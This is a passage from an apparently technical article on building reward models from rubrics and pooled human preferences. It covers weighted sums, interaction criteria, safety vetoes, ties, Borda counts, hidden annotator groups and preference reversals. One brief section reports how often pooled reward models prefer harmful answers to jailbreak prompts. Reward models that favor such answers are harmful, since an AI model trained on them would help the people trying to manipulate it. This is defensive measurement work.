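Finer grades don't help if the rubric still adds points for correctness to points for citation quality, because the citation points still have to be higher in the first pair and lower in the second. Separate criteria for tone or length don't help either, because the four responses may be identical in those respects.

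When the weights of an additive rubric are learned from data, the weight on citations is a compromise between their effects on correct and wrong answers. Suppose the judge assigns a utility of 3 to correct answers with citations, 2 to correct answers without them, 1 to wrong answers without them, and 0 to wrong answers with them. If the four kinds of response are equally common, a citation weight of 0 minimizes squared error, but it ties cited and uncited answers that are equally correct. If three quarters of the answers are correct, and half of the correct and half of the wrong answers have citations, the best weight is 0.5, which rewards wrong answers for citing sources. More data from the same mix of responses won't fix this, because no set of weights can reproduce the judge's ordering, a problem called a failure of realizability.

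An *interaction criterion*, which checks for a combination of qualities, does fix it. Suppose the rubric gives 50 points for a correct answer, −10 for citations, and 30 for an answer that is both correct and has citations:

| Response | Correct | Citations | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, with citations | 50 | −10 | 30 | 70 |
| Correct, without citations | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Wrong, without citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
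| Wrong, with citations | 0 | −10 | 0 | −10 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses a related method that groups criteria and awards a group's points only if the response meets every criterion in it. This prevents a response from making up for a critical failure by meeting easy criteria. In the citation example, a group for "correct and cited" would stop rewarding citations in wrong answers, but the rubric would still need a penalty to rank the wrong answer with citations last. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead represents the dependencies between criteria as a graph and computes the reward from the graph.

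The difficulty is knowing which combinations of criteria matter. Ten criteria form 45 pairs and 1,024 possible patterns of met and unmet criteria. A rubric with a separate weight for every pattern could put the patterns in any order, but someone would have to choose 1,024 weights. Even that rubric couldn't represent a judge with cyclic preferences.

Developers can avoid choosing a formula by showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score. The survey *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026) reports that this worked better than a weighted sum in the *Rubrics as Rewards* experiments. The judge can then account for interactions between criteria, but developers can no longer see or adjust the weights, and the order of the criteria in the prompt may affect the score.

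### Vetoes

If the checks are yes-or-no and only the ordering matters, a weighted sum can ensure that no unsafe response beats a safe one by giving safety a large enough weight. This is true although the survey gives safety's veto as an example of a nonlinear relation between criteria.

In the wine-stain rubric, safety for wool is worth 50 points and the other three criteria are worth 50 in total. A response that recommends bleach but meets the other three criteria therefore ties with a safe response that meets none of them. Raising the weight on safety to 51 puts every safe response above every unsafe one. In general, a criterion always takes priority only if its weight is greater than the sum of all the others. Safety always counts in a response's favor, unlike citations for the judge above, so its weight should always be positive.

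The weights in *Rubrics as Rewards* let optional criteria outweigh an essential one. Under the paper's instructions, a response that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but it loses only 5 points and can gain 6 by meeting three optional criteria worth 2 points each.

If safety has a continuous score, no finite weight can ensure that it always outweighs the other criteria. Two responses can differ in safety by an arbitrarily small amount, so for any weight, some differences are small enough for the other criteria to outweigh.

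*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead uses a gate, which gives zero to any response that scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion. The gate ranks failing responses below passing ones, as a large weight would, but it also makes all failing responses tie. This does little harm in best-of-n selection as long as one candidate passes. In reinforcement learning, however, if all of a model's responses fail, the reward doesn't distinguish the better ones from the worse.

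The gate also gives zero to any response with two or more partial failures, meaning scores from 0.5 up to 1 on essential criteria. A weighted sum can't reproduce this rule, because with fixed weights a partial failure on a given criterion lowers the total by the same amount whether or not there is another one. To match the gate, the deduction for a first partial failure would have to be small enough for a strong response to make up on the additional criteria, and the deduction for a second would have to be larger than those criteria can add.

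### Ties between responses

Ten equally weighted yes-or-no criteria have 1,024 possible patterns of answers but only 11 possible totals, from 0 to 10, and 252 of the patterns total 5. Unequal weights help separate the patterns, but they don't guarantee each one a different total. The wine-stain rubric, for example, has 16 patterns but only 13 totals. Response B scored 75 for being safe, clear and brief, and a rambling response that is safe and warns against hot water would also score 75.

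Ties become more common as responses improve. Suppose each response meets each of the ten criteria with probability 0.5, independently. Two responses then tie 18% of the time. At a probability of 0.9, they tie 31% of the time, and at least two out of eight responses get perfect scores 83% of the time. A rubric that works well for a weak model may therefore not distinguish among the best responses of a stronger one.

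*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) found that 41–42% of response pairs tied on strict rules. It broke these ties using the average score on softer criteria, which a judge scored from 0 to 100. Among the tied pairs, this average favored the preferred response 58–59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it broke many ties but not very reliably.

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from educational testing. They treat the criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty and in how sharply they separate good responses from poor ones, then estimate the quality that best explains which criteria each response passes and fails. With equally sharp criteria, their method told apart the responses in 83% of pairs with equal pass counts on a medical dataset and 39% on a science dataset.

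A small model trained with these estimates as the reward met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than one trained on weighted totals, though each was trained only once. This suggests that the extra distinctions help training, but doesn't show that a judge would break the ties the same way. The method also assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality. Meeting another criterion always raises a response's estimate, so the method can't represent the judge who dislikes citations in wrong answers.

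### From a rubric to a preference, but not back

Totals imply a winner, but a winner doesn't reveal which criteria either response met, even to someone who knows the weights.

With the wine-stain rubric, two responses can have 16 × 16 = 256 combinations of patterns. They tie in 22 of these, and each response wins in half of the other 234. Learning that A beats B therefore leaves 117 possibilities. For example, A may have won because only A was safe for wool, or both may have been unsafe and A was shorter. A developer who wants to fix B's faults needs to know which of these happened.

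Many errors in the checks also disappear when scores are converted to preferences. In the audit of GPT-4o's checks, the human and model totals implied the same preference for 96.0% of 50 pairs, compared with 90.9% agreement on the weighted criteria. This helps a developer who only needs the winner, but a high rate of correct winners can hide mistakes in the checks.

### When nobody states the weights

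Some rubrics list criteria without saying how to trade them off. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to someone asking how to get to campus. The first describes two ways to travel and mentions the cost. The second recommends one option in at most 12 words. Each reply meets a different two of the four criteria. If the first reply's criteria have weights of 0.35 each and the second's have weights of 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30, but if the weights are swapped, the second wins by the same margin.

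To find out what model judges do in such cases, Pan and colleagues told six of them which response was better on each of five criteria, so the judges didn't have to assess any text. The researchers instructed the judges to name a winner only if one response was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and explicitly ruled out majority voting.

All six models handled every clear win and every exact tie correctly. But when each response was better on at least one criterion, they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 cases, depending on the model. All 577 times a model chose the same response in both display orders in these cases, it chose the one that won on more criteria. These models were in effect giving the criteria equal weights, even though they were instructed not to.

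Three models with reasoning turned on broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a missing trade-off. GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model, judged 400 cases with full response texts and no stated rule for conflicts. In 29.8% of them, it named a winner without stating the trade-off it relied on. A developer who wants a particular trade-off needs to state it or calculate the total outside the model.

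### Do rubrics predict what people prefer?

Li and colleagues tested CriterAlign on 3,785 examples from BigCodeReward, a dataset in which people compare two programs for the same task and vote for one or a tie. Qwen2.5-VL-32B was the judge throughout. A model generates the criteria in the basic rubrics below. To refine them, a model splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes redundant or misaligned ones.

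| What the model judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Each program separately, basic rubric | 47.5–50.3% |
| Each program separately, refined rubric | 51.2–55.0% |
| Both programs together on each criterion, refined rubric | 61.8% |
| Both programs together, one overall judgment | 60.4% |

The basic rubrics with separate checks did only slightly better than always voting for the first program, which would match people's choices 45.0% of the time. Yes-or-no checks may be too coarse here, because two web pages can both pass as "visually appealing" even when a person who sees them side by side clearly prefers one.

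Comparing 61.8% with the result for the basic rubrics exaggerates the benefit of judging pairs, because the criteria also differ. The refined rubrics are a fairer comparison. The 61.8% also relies on a final model call, rather than a weighted sum, to turn the verdicts on the criteria into an overall choice. With separate checks and the same kind of final call, agreement was 51.2% or 53.3%, depending on the prompt. Judging each criterion on the pair therefore adds at least 8.5 points.

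There is much less evidence that the rubric itself helped. Judging pairs on each criterion scored only 1.4 points higher than making one overall judgment, and each of the two scores has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The complete CriterAlign system reached 66.3%, but it also includes written guidance derived from other human votes. With the same guidance, the judge that made one overall judgment reached 64.4%.

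Judging programs in pairs also makes the verdicts depend on the order in which the programs are shown. The program shown first won 44.4% of the criterion verdicts, and the one shown second won 31.5%. Li and colleagues repeated the checks with the order reversed and discarded the roughly one third of verdicts that changed.

A rubric helped much more in a study by Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*. They work on Yuanbao Search, a commercial search engine from Tencent in which a language model writes an answer from a small set of web documents. People compared 2,000 pairs of document sets, not answers. A reward model then scored each set, and the researchers counted how often the set with the higher score was the one people preferred:

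| Scoring method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| No rubric | 68.7% |
| Full rubric | 79.3% |
| Equal weights | 79.0% |
| Criteria from one model instead of three | 77.7% |
| No detailed criteria drawn from the documents | 74.3% |
| No negative criteria | 72.8% |

Each of the last four rows shows the full rubric with one feature removed. Removing the negative criteria lowered performance by 6.5 points, and removing the detailed ones lowered it by 5.0. This supports the requirement for complete criteria, since a rubric without negative criteria can't penalize a document set for its defects.

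Equal weights did only 0.3 points worse, a difference of about six pairs out of 2,000, which is well within sampling error. Weights can change the winner only when each document set meets some criterion that the other doesn't, and even then most reasonable weights may favor the same set. The rubric may also give important topics more weight by splitting them into more criteria. An important topic with five criteria counts for more than a minor one with two, even when every criterion has the same weight. *Not All Criteria Matter* shows that equal weights can produce a bad ordering, but that seems to have been rare in this dataset.

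### Why the two studies differ

CriterAlign's results seem to suggest that rubrics are barely useful, and Yuanbao's that they are very useful. Much of the difference comes from what each study used as its baseline:

| | Each candidate judged separately | Both candidates judged together |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | Yuanbao 68.7% | CriterAlign 60.4% |
| Rubric | Yuanbao 79.3%, CriterAlign 47.5–55.0% | CriterAlign 61.8% |

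Yuanbao's baseline scores each document set separately, so the study shows that a rubric improves separate scoring. CriterAlign's baseline compares the two programs directly, and it did better than separate checks against a rubric. Both findings could hold for the same data. CriterAlign doesn't test separate scoring without a rubric, and Yuanbao doesn't test direct comparison. Testing separate scoring and direct comparison on the same pairs, each with and without a rubric, would show how much the rubric and the comparison each contribute.

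The percentages aren't comparable. People in the programming study could choose a tie, and did so in 11.6% of votes, whereas Lu and colleagues describe judging which document set was better.

Rubrics may also suit some tasks better than others. It is easy to check whether a set of documents contains a product's price, but a preference between two games or web pages may depend on how they look and feel. The people in the Yuanbao study also judged the document sets on usefulness, time-sensitivity, authority and freshness, so their verdicts may have been closer to a rubric than a free vote between two programs would be. Before relying on a rubric for a new task, a developer should test both the rubric and a single overall judgment against a sample of pairs that people have already compared.

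### Agreement on qualities, disagreement on winners

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) investigated why model judges disagree. They collected 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets and had 21 models choose the better response. The models also chose which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as specificity, humor and correctness.

With two models excluded for strong position bias, pairs of models that chose the same winner agreed on 91.9% of the attribute comparisons, and pairs that chose different winners agreed on 85.9%. For one pair of home workout plans, all 19 models found plan B more specific, and the 18 that gave consistent answers on insight found plan A more insightful. But 8 models preferred one plan overall and 11 preferred the other.

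A small study with people gave a similar result. On 21 pairs chosen because models disagreed about them, seven people agreed with each other on 92.8% of attribute comparisons but only 57.6% of overall choices. Overall agreement was low partly because the chosen pairs were difficult, and the study covered only two or three attributes per pair.

Judges can have high average agreement and still disagree on the most important attributes. When two model judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on factual accuracy only 64.2% and on the correctness of the final answer 66.0%. Guessing would produce about 50% agreement. Part of the disagreement about winners therefore comes from different judgments about the facts.

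The rest may come from judges weighting the attributes differently. Cao and colleagues fitted a weighted sum of the attribute judgments to each judge's overall choices. The weights were stable across different halves of the data but differed between judges. One model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more to empathy than to correctness.

These weighted sums predicted about 82% of a judge's choices, which suggests that an additive rubric can reproduce a judge's ordering well but far from perfectly. The other 18% could come from inconsistent choices, missing attributes or interactions like the one between correctness and citations. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that judges may combine attributes in ways a linear model can't capture, or weigh them differently depending on the prompt.

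They then left the attribute judgments unchanged and fitted new weights to the reference labels in each dataset. Average accuracy on new pairs rose from 66.48% for the judges' original choices to 71.97%. This doesn't contradict Yuanbao's small loss from equal weights, because Yuanbao compares two ways of weighting a rubric, while Cao and colleagues compare a fitted rubric with the judge's overall choice. Their gain shows that changing the weights can bring a judge closer to a chosen standard, but not how much worse equal weights would have been.

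Pan and colleagues studied the same issue using MultiPref, a dataset in which people rated pairs of responses on separate criteria and also chose an overall winner. They looked at comparisons where one response was rated better on at least one criterion and worse on none. When they used a person's own ratings, that response differed from the person's overall choice only 0.6% of the time. When they used the average of other people's ratings instead, the figure rose to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons.

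The 0.6% shows that one person's criterion ratings and overall choice nearly always agree when the criteria don't conflict. Some of this consistency may come from a halo effect, in which a person who likes a response overall also rates it higher on each criterion. The 28.8% shows that one group's criterion ratings can predict someone else's choice poorly, even when no weights are involved. People are likely to agree more on which response is more specific than on which is better on some criterion, so agreement on attributes in *JudgeProfile* doesn't guarantee agreement on the ratings a rubric needs.

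## Combining the judgments of people who disagree

A scorer usually learns from many people's answers, and each format pools those answers differently. Two formats can therefore produce opposite orderings even when every person has one stable utility and applies it to every question.

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to response B by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B to A by 10. Give each person's less liked response a utility of 0:

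| Response | 60% of people | 40% of people | Mean utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

If people report these utilities as scores, a scorer trained with squared error learns the means and ranks B first. If they instead compare the two responses, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the larger group picks A 95% of the time and the smaller group almost never does. A wins about 0.6 × 0.95 = 57% of the comparisons, so a scorer trained on them ranks A first. One judge's skewed noise had the same effect in the teasing example, but here each person's opinion of each response stays fixed.

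A short rating scale can hide the conflict. If the scale stops at 4, B's mean falls to 1.6 and A comes first in both formats. With rubrics, the result depends on when the developer averages people's judgments. The CoVal formula averages people's ratings of each criterion before adding up a response's points, so strong feelings about a criterion count for more than weak ones.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

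*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a judgment but isn't available to the scorer, such as who the judge is, which instructions they followed and what mood they were in.

Their example is an assistant for college applicants that learns from its customers' feedback. One question is whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of students and raises it by 20 for the other 20%. Including it raises mean utility by 3.2, but 80% of comparisons favor leaving it out.

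The *Borda count* of a response is its average chance of winning against the other responses in the set. In elections, each voter usually gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it, which produces the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training orders responses by Borda count if there are unlimited comparisons, every pair is equally common, and the scorer can give each response any number.

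The proof uses the earlier observation that the best fit reproduces each response's average win rate. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted chance of beating each opponent, so its average win rate must also be higher. Regression on utilities still orders responses by their mean utility.

One might expect the two orders to agree whenever the majority sides with the mean. This example from the paper shows that they need not:

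| Response | 60% of people | 30% of people | 10% of people | Mean utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |

A majority prefers A to B, A to C and B to C, and the means fall in the same order. Bradley–Terry training still ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time.

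The two orders agree if people's departures from each response's mean utility are independent and have the same distribution for every response, which is the same condition that made one judge's noise harmless. The proof also requires that even a small lead in mean utility changes who wins some of the time. These conditions suit random error better than taste, since someone who likes one long response will probably like the next one too. The 60/40 example violates them badly. The distributions differ, because utilities for A are 1.2 above its mean or 1.8 below it, while those for B are 6 above or 4 below. The departures are also not independent, because everyone who is above the mean on one response is below it on the other.

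When the orders differ, collecting more comparisons won't recover the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only the winners can always recover it, because a win doesn't show how much better the winner was, as in the example of the teasing reply.

### An experiment with two sets of instructions

To test the effect of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts largely revealed which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the other criterion. They then trained scorers and tested them on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

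| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Picks the more helpful answer to an ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled scorer often lets helpfulness outweigh harm. To address this, the researchers use a scorer that predicts a distribution of utilities for each response, which can show where the labels conflict. Ranking responses by the 1st percentile of that distribution reduced the jailbreak rate to 20.3% with one kind of distribution and 13.4% with another, and lowered helpfulness accuracy by about two points. Ranking by the mean of the same distributions gave jailbreak rates of 30.5% and 32.1%, worse than the ordinary scorer, so the gain came from caution about disputed responses.

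The experiment shows that pooling two objectives has a drawback. It doesn't compare the mean with the Borda count, because the data contain no utilities or ratings. The new method still learns only from comparisons, so the impossibility result applies to it too, and its average isn't guaranteed to be the mean utility.

### What an even split can mean

When people split 50–50 on a pair, they may be in two opposed camps, or they may all be undecided. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases, but that two additions to the questionnaire can: asking the same person again and letting people abstain.

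| Population | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | Abstain when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a preference, but it keeps changing | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always choose A and half always choose B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The gap between the first two rates measures stable disagreement. It can also be calculated by counting each choice of A as +1 and each choice of B as −1, averaging each person's answers over many repeats, and halving the variance of these averages across people. In the 60/40 example, two people disagree 49% of the time, while one person changes their answer 5% of the time. The 44-point gap is evidence of a stable split, but it doesn't measure how strongly each side cares, which is 3 units for one and 10 for the other.

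The method assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, so people who remember their first answer will look more stable than they are. Saravanan and colleagues also point out that a stable difference may come from different readings of the instructions, and that an abstention may mean a tie, a refusal or no view. They tested the theory only on simulated data that fit its assumptions.

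*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests excluding or downweighting answers from people who have no real preference. One sign of this is that a person often answers the same question differently when asked again. Disagreement between people isn't enough reason to discount their answers, because two groups can have clear but opposing preferences.

### Identifying the groups from choices among three

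Repeats can show that groups exist, but to serve each group, a developer also needs to know what that group prefers. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) proves that asking each person to compare two responses once can't reveal each group's preferences, however many people take part, but that asking each person to choose once among three responses can, under certain assumptions.

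Suppose a formal response, a neutral one and a casual one have formality of 2, 0 and −2. In one population, half the people get utility equal to a response's formality, and the other half get utility equal to minus its formality. In a second population, nobody cares about formality.

| Population | Any two responses | First choice: formal | First choice: neutral | First choice: casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
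| Half like formality, half dislike it | 50–50 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
| Nobody cares | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The two groups' preferences cancel out in every pair, but not in the choice among three responses, because each group has a different favorite and few people put the neutral response first.

The general result comes from econometrics and concerns the distribution of preferences in the population. It assumes that:

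- each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, such as formality;
- each person chooses according to the exponential formula of the Plackett–Luce model;
- the features vary continuously in every direction around zero;
- people's weights are unrelated to which responses they see;
- very large weights are rare enough for the distribution's averages to determine it.

The choice formula matters most here, because groups with different preferences show up as departures from it in the pooled data. Two nearly identical items in the list cause a similar departure even if everyone has the same preferences, so a developer could mistake that departure for evidence of a hidden group.

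A full ranking of three options also works because it includes the first choice. Many comparisons from the same person can work too, but they must vary in at least as many independent ways as there are features, and the developer must know how often the person would make each choice. Chidambaram and colleagues consider this impractical for realistic scorers, which have very many features.

They tested the idea on simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each person made one choice between short self-descriptions. The training method alternates between estimating who belongs to which group and training a language model for each group. The table shows how often the best model for each personality favored the preferred description:

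| Training data | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One choice between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| One choice among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Large dataset with known groups | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped with the two opposites, as the theory predicts, but part of the gain may be because a choice among three gives more information than a choice between two. Giving the scorer the groups helped far more, though that scorer also had more data.

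### When everyone prefers the lower-ranked response

If everyone prefers D to C, any reasonable way of combining their judgments should rank D above C. The Borda count always does, because anyone who prefers C to some third response also prefers D to it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that D may not rank above C when the scorer is *linear*, meaning that it multiplies each feature of a response by a weight and adds up the results.

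Here is a smaller version of the example in their proof. Among 100 people, 90 value each unit of detail at 1 and each unit of warmth at 2. The other 10 value each unit of detail at −1 and don't care about warmth. Everyone always picks the response with the higher utility, and all six pairs of responses are compared equally often.

| Response | Detail | Warmth | Utility for the 90 | Utility for the 10 | Learned score |
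|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 20 | 61 | −21 | 2.93 |
| B | 11 | 20 | 51 | −11 | 1.95 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.04 |

All 100 people prefer D to C, but the scorer ranks C higher. Log loss is lowest with weights of about 0.099 for detail and 0.043 for warmth. The comparisons that involve A or B largely determine these weights, because those pairs differ by at least ten units on some feature. C and D differ by only one unit on each feature, so weights that put D first would raise the loss on the other pairs more than they would lower it on this one.

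A linear scorer can produce the correct order. The weights of the 90 give A, B, D, C, which agrees with the majority on every pair, but minimizing the loss doesn't select those weights. Ge and colleagues prove that a wide class of convex losses, including the usual log loss, can fail in this way.

Their alternative gives each response a *Copeland score*, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote. The method looks at the responses that some set of weights can rank first and picks the one with the highest score. It then fills second place the same way, and so on. It never places a response above one that everyone prefers to it. In the example, it returns A, B, D, C.

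Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and the proof doesn't show how often real scorers make this mistake. A neural scorer is linear in the features of its last layer, but it usually has many of them, and training can change them. A rubric whose weights come from comparisons has far fewer features, so it is probably more prone to this mistake. The mistake can't be detected in most preference datasets, because they have only one vote per pair, which doesn't show whether everyone agrees.

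### Should strong preferences count for more?

No training result can settle whether A or B *should* come first in the 60/40 example. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) argues that the average reward across types of user is the best target for a single model that serves them all. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, calls satisfying users on average a minimal requirement and questions whether training on comparisons meets it. According to *The Sign Estimator*, the standard method can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. In the student-aid example, the standard method gives up a large benefit to some students for a small convenience to others.

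The mean only makes sense if one person's unit of utility is worth the same as another's. If we rescale each person's utilities in the 60/40 example to run from 0 to 1, the means become 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and the order reverses. We can't tell from people's choices which scale is right. Under Bradley–Terry, a larger gap between two utilities means a person chooses more consistently, so a careful judge appears to care more than a hurried one.

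Ratings have the same problem, because raters use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, raters' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a five-point scale. One rater gave the top or bottom score 10% of the time, and another 81%. Someone who uses the extremes has more influence on the mean, whether or not they feel more strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and that concern would remain even if raters' units were comparable.

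The Borda count avoids comparing different people's units by replacing each person's utility for a response with its percentile among that person's utilities for the whole set. However, this makes the order of two responses depend on which others are in the set. In the earlier example with three responses, B comes first, but if we remove C, A beats B by 60% to 40%, even though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. For a scorer, the set is whatever responses the developer chose to compare, so changing the model that writes them can change which group's preference the scores reflect.

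People can also manipulate the Borda count. Suppose 60% rank three responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, A, C. A has a Borda count of 80% and B has 70%. If the smaller group falsely ranks A last, A drops to 60% and B wins. Exaggerating is at least as easy with ratings, where a person can report a larger gap between responses.

Chidambaram and colleagues instead propose minimizing the largest loss that any group suffers compared with getting its own best model. If a single response must serve everyone in the 60/40 example, this goal favors B, because the larger group would lose 3 units under B, while the smaller group would lose 10 under A. This goal still requires comparing units between people. Training a separate scorer for each group avoids that comparison, but only if the system can tell which group a user belongs to.

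The mean is easiest to defend when something besides people's scores shows what is at stake, such as whether a student can afford college. When the only evidence of a strong preference is that someone gave extreme scores, the Borda count is easier to defend than the mean, as long as the responses being compared resemble the candidate set.

### Records that keep the choice open

A developer who stores only the winner of each comparison, without recording who chose it, can calculate Borda counts or Copeland scores, but not mean utilities. The developer can't even calculate how many people would put each response first. If one person ranks three responses B, A, C and another ranks them C, A, B, every pair splits evenly. The same is true if the rankings are A, B, C and C, B, A, but someone puts A first only in the second case.

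*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares data collection to designing a ballot, which includes the comparison protocol, the instructions and the set of responses people see. These belong in the dataset along with the answers:

| What to record | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| A pseudonym for the person behind each judgment | Looking for groups, training separate scorers or weighting people differently |
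| Each person's scores for the same reference responses | Checking how people use the scale before averaging their scores |
| Every response shown, and how often each pair appeared | Recalculating Borda counts for a different set or mix of pairs |
| The exact instructions | Separating objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness |
| Repeated answers from the same person | Telling stable disagreement from changing answers |
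| Ties, refusals and "can't decide" as separate answers | Finding pairs on which people have no preference |
| Full rankings, or first choices among three or more | Studying hidden groups, and counting first choices |

Reference scores don't prove that two people's units are equal, so anyone who uses the mean still needs to state and defend the assumption that they are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* finds that even minimal information about annotators can improve training, but that reliably learning the best model for the average user requires full feedback from every type of user.

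Developers can limit repeated questions and the option to abstain to a sample of the data. Saravanan and colleagues suggest ordinary forced choices for most of the data and repeated questions for a smaller calibration set. The annotator's pseudonym, the instructions and the list of responses are worth keeping for every judgment, because a developer can rarely reconstruct them later.

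## Checking whether the question changes the judgment

In an earlier example, a judge gave a kind but evasive reply a higher mean score than a blunt, accurate one, then picked the blunt reply in most side-by-side comparisons. The judge gave the evasion more weight when both replies were in view, so the reversal didn't come from a cap or training loss. Psychologists have reported similar reversals in people for more than fifty years, and newer experiments suggest that they occur in model judges too.

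### Choosing a bet and pricing it

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) paired bets that were worth about the same on average. One bet in each pair was safe, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The other was a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

In one experiment, 173 students said which bet in each of six pairs they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. If both answers reflected the same utility, students should have set a higher price on the bet they chose in each pair.

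| | Higher price for the safe bet | Higher price for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time but gave it the higher price in only 11.6% of cases. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals. On a scale from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong), students who chose the safe bet rated their preference at 3.10 on average when they later reversed it, and at 3.06 when they didn't.

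Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. This inflates the price of a long shot. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. One participant said his assessment of a bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

Preference reversals persisted when people played for real money. Of 14 students who received detailed instructions and several chances to revise their answers before playing the bets, 11 still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

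### Could one format simply be noisier?

Perhaps people have a single preference but make more mistakes when they name prices than when they choose, which can make one kind of reversal more common than the other. Suppose 80% of people prefer the safe bet and 20% prefer the long shot. Everyone chooses the bet they prefer, but 30% of each group price the bets in the wrong order. Then 24% of people choose the safe bet and price the long shot higher, while 6% do the opposite.

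Mistakes of this kind can shrink a majority toward an even split, but they can't reverse it. In this example, the safe bet would still get the higher price 62% of the time. The students who played for money chose the safe bet in 57% of cases but gave it the higher price in 30%, so the majority did reverse. There were only 14 of them, though, so the 57% is uncertain.

Lichtenstein and Slovic tested the idea formally, using a model with one error rate for choices and another for prices. If a share p of people truly prefer the safe bet, the four percentages in the table determine p(1 − p), which cannot exceed 0.25. All three of their experiments gave 0.27 or more. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, but the observed rates were 42.5% and 3.1%.

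The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment that varied the bets, with 66 students and 49 pairs of bets. The students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot had the larger possible loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The size of the losses had no such effect on prices. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the ratio of the prizes had almost no relation to their choices (−0.03).

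Extra noise in one format would weaken the influence of *every* feature in that format, so it couldn't make losses matter only for choices and winnings mainly for prices.

### Choice against matching

People's answers can depend on the question even when they see both options. In a *matching* task, a person sees two options with one number missing and fills in the value that would make them equally attractive. For example, response A has no errors and takes four minutes to read, while response B has one error. What reading time would make B just as good as A? Someone who answers "two minutes" should pick a one-minute version of B over A.

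Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012, reprinting work from 1988) explain in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* why that person may still pick A. Under their *prominence principle*, people give the attribute they consider most important more weight when choosing than when matching. If that attribute is accuracy, the judge will often pick the accurate response even when the other is shorter than the judge asked for.

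A developer who sets rubric weights by asking a judge how much brevity would make up for an error is asking a matching question. The rubric's totals may then give accuracy less weight than the same judge does when choosing between responses.

Psychologists disagree about why the question changes the ordering. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to rate how attractive gambles were and to say how much they would pay for them. Their ratings and prices put the gambles in different orders. The results didn't fit the contingent-weighting theory, and Mellers and colleagues propose instead that people switch to a different way of combining the information when the question changes.

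### The dinnerware study

Choosing between two bets differs from pricing one in both the kind of answer people give and the number of bets they see. In *Less Is Better*, Hsee (1998) kept the question the same and varied only what people saw.

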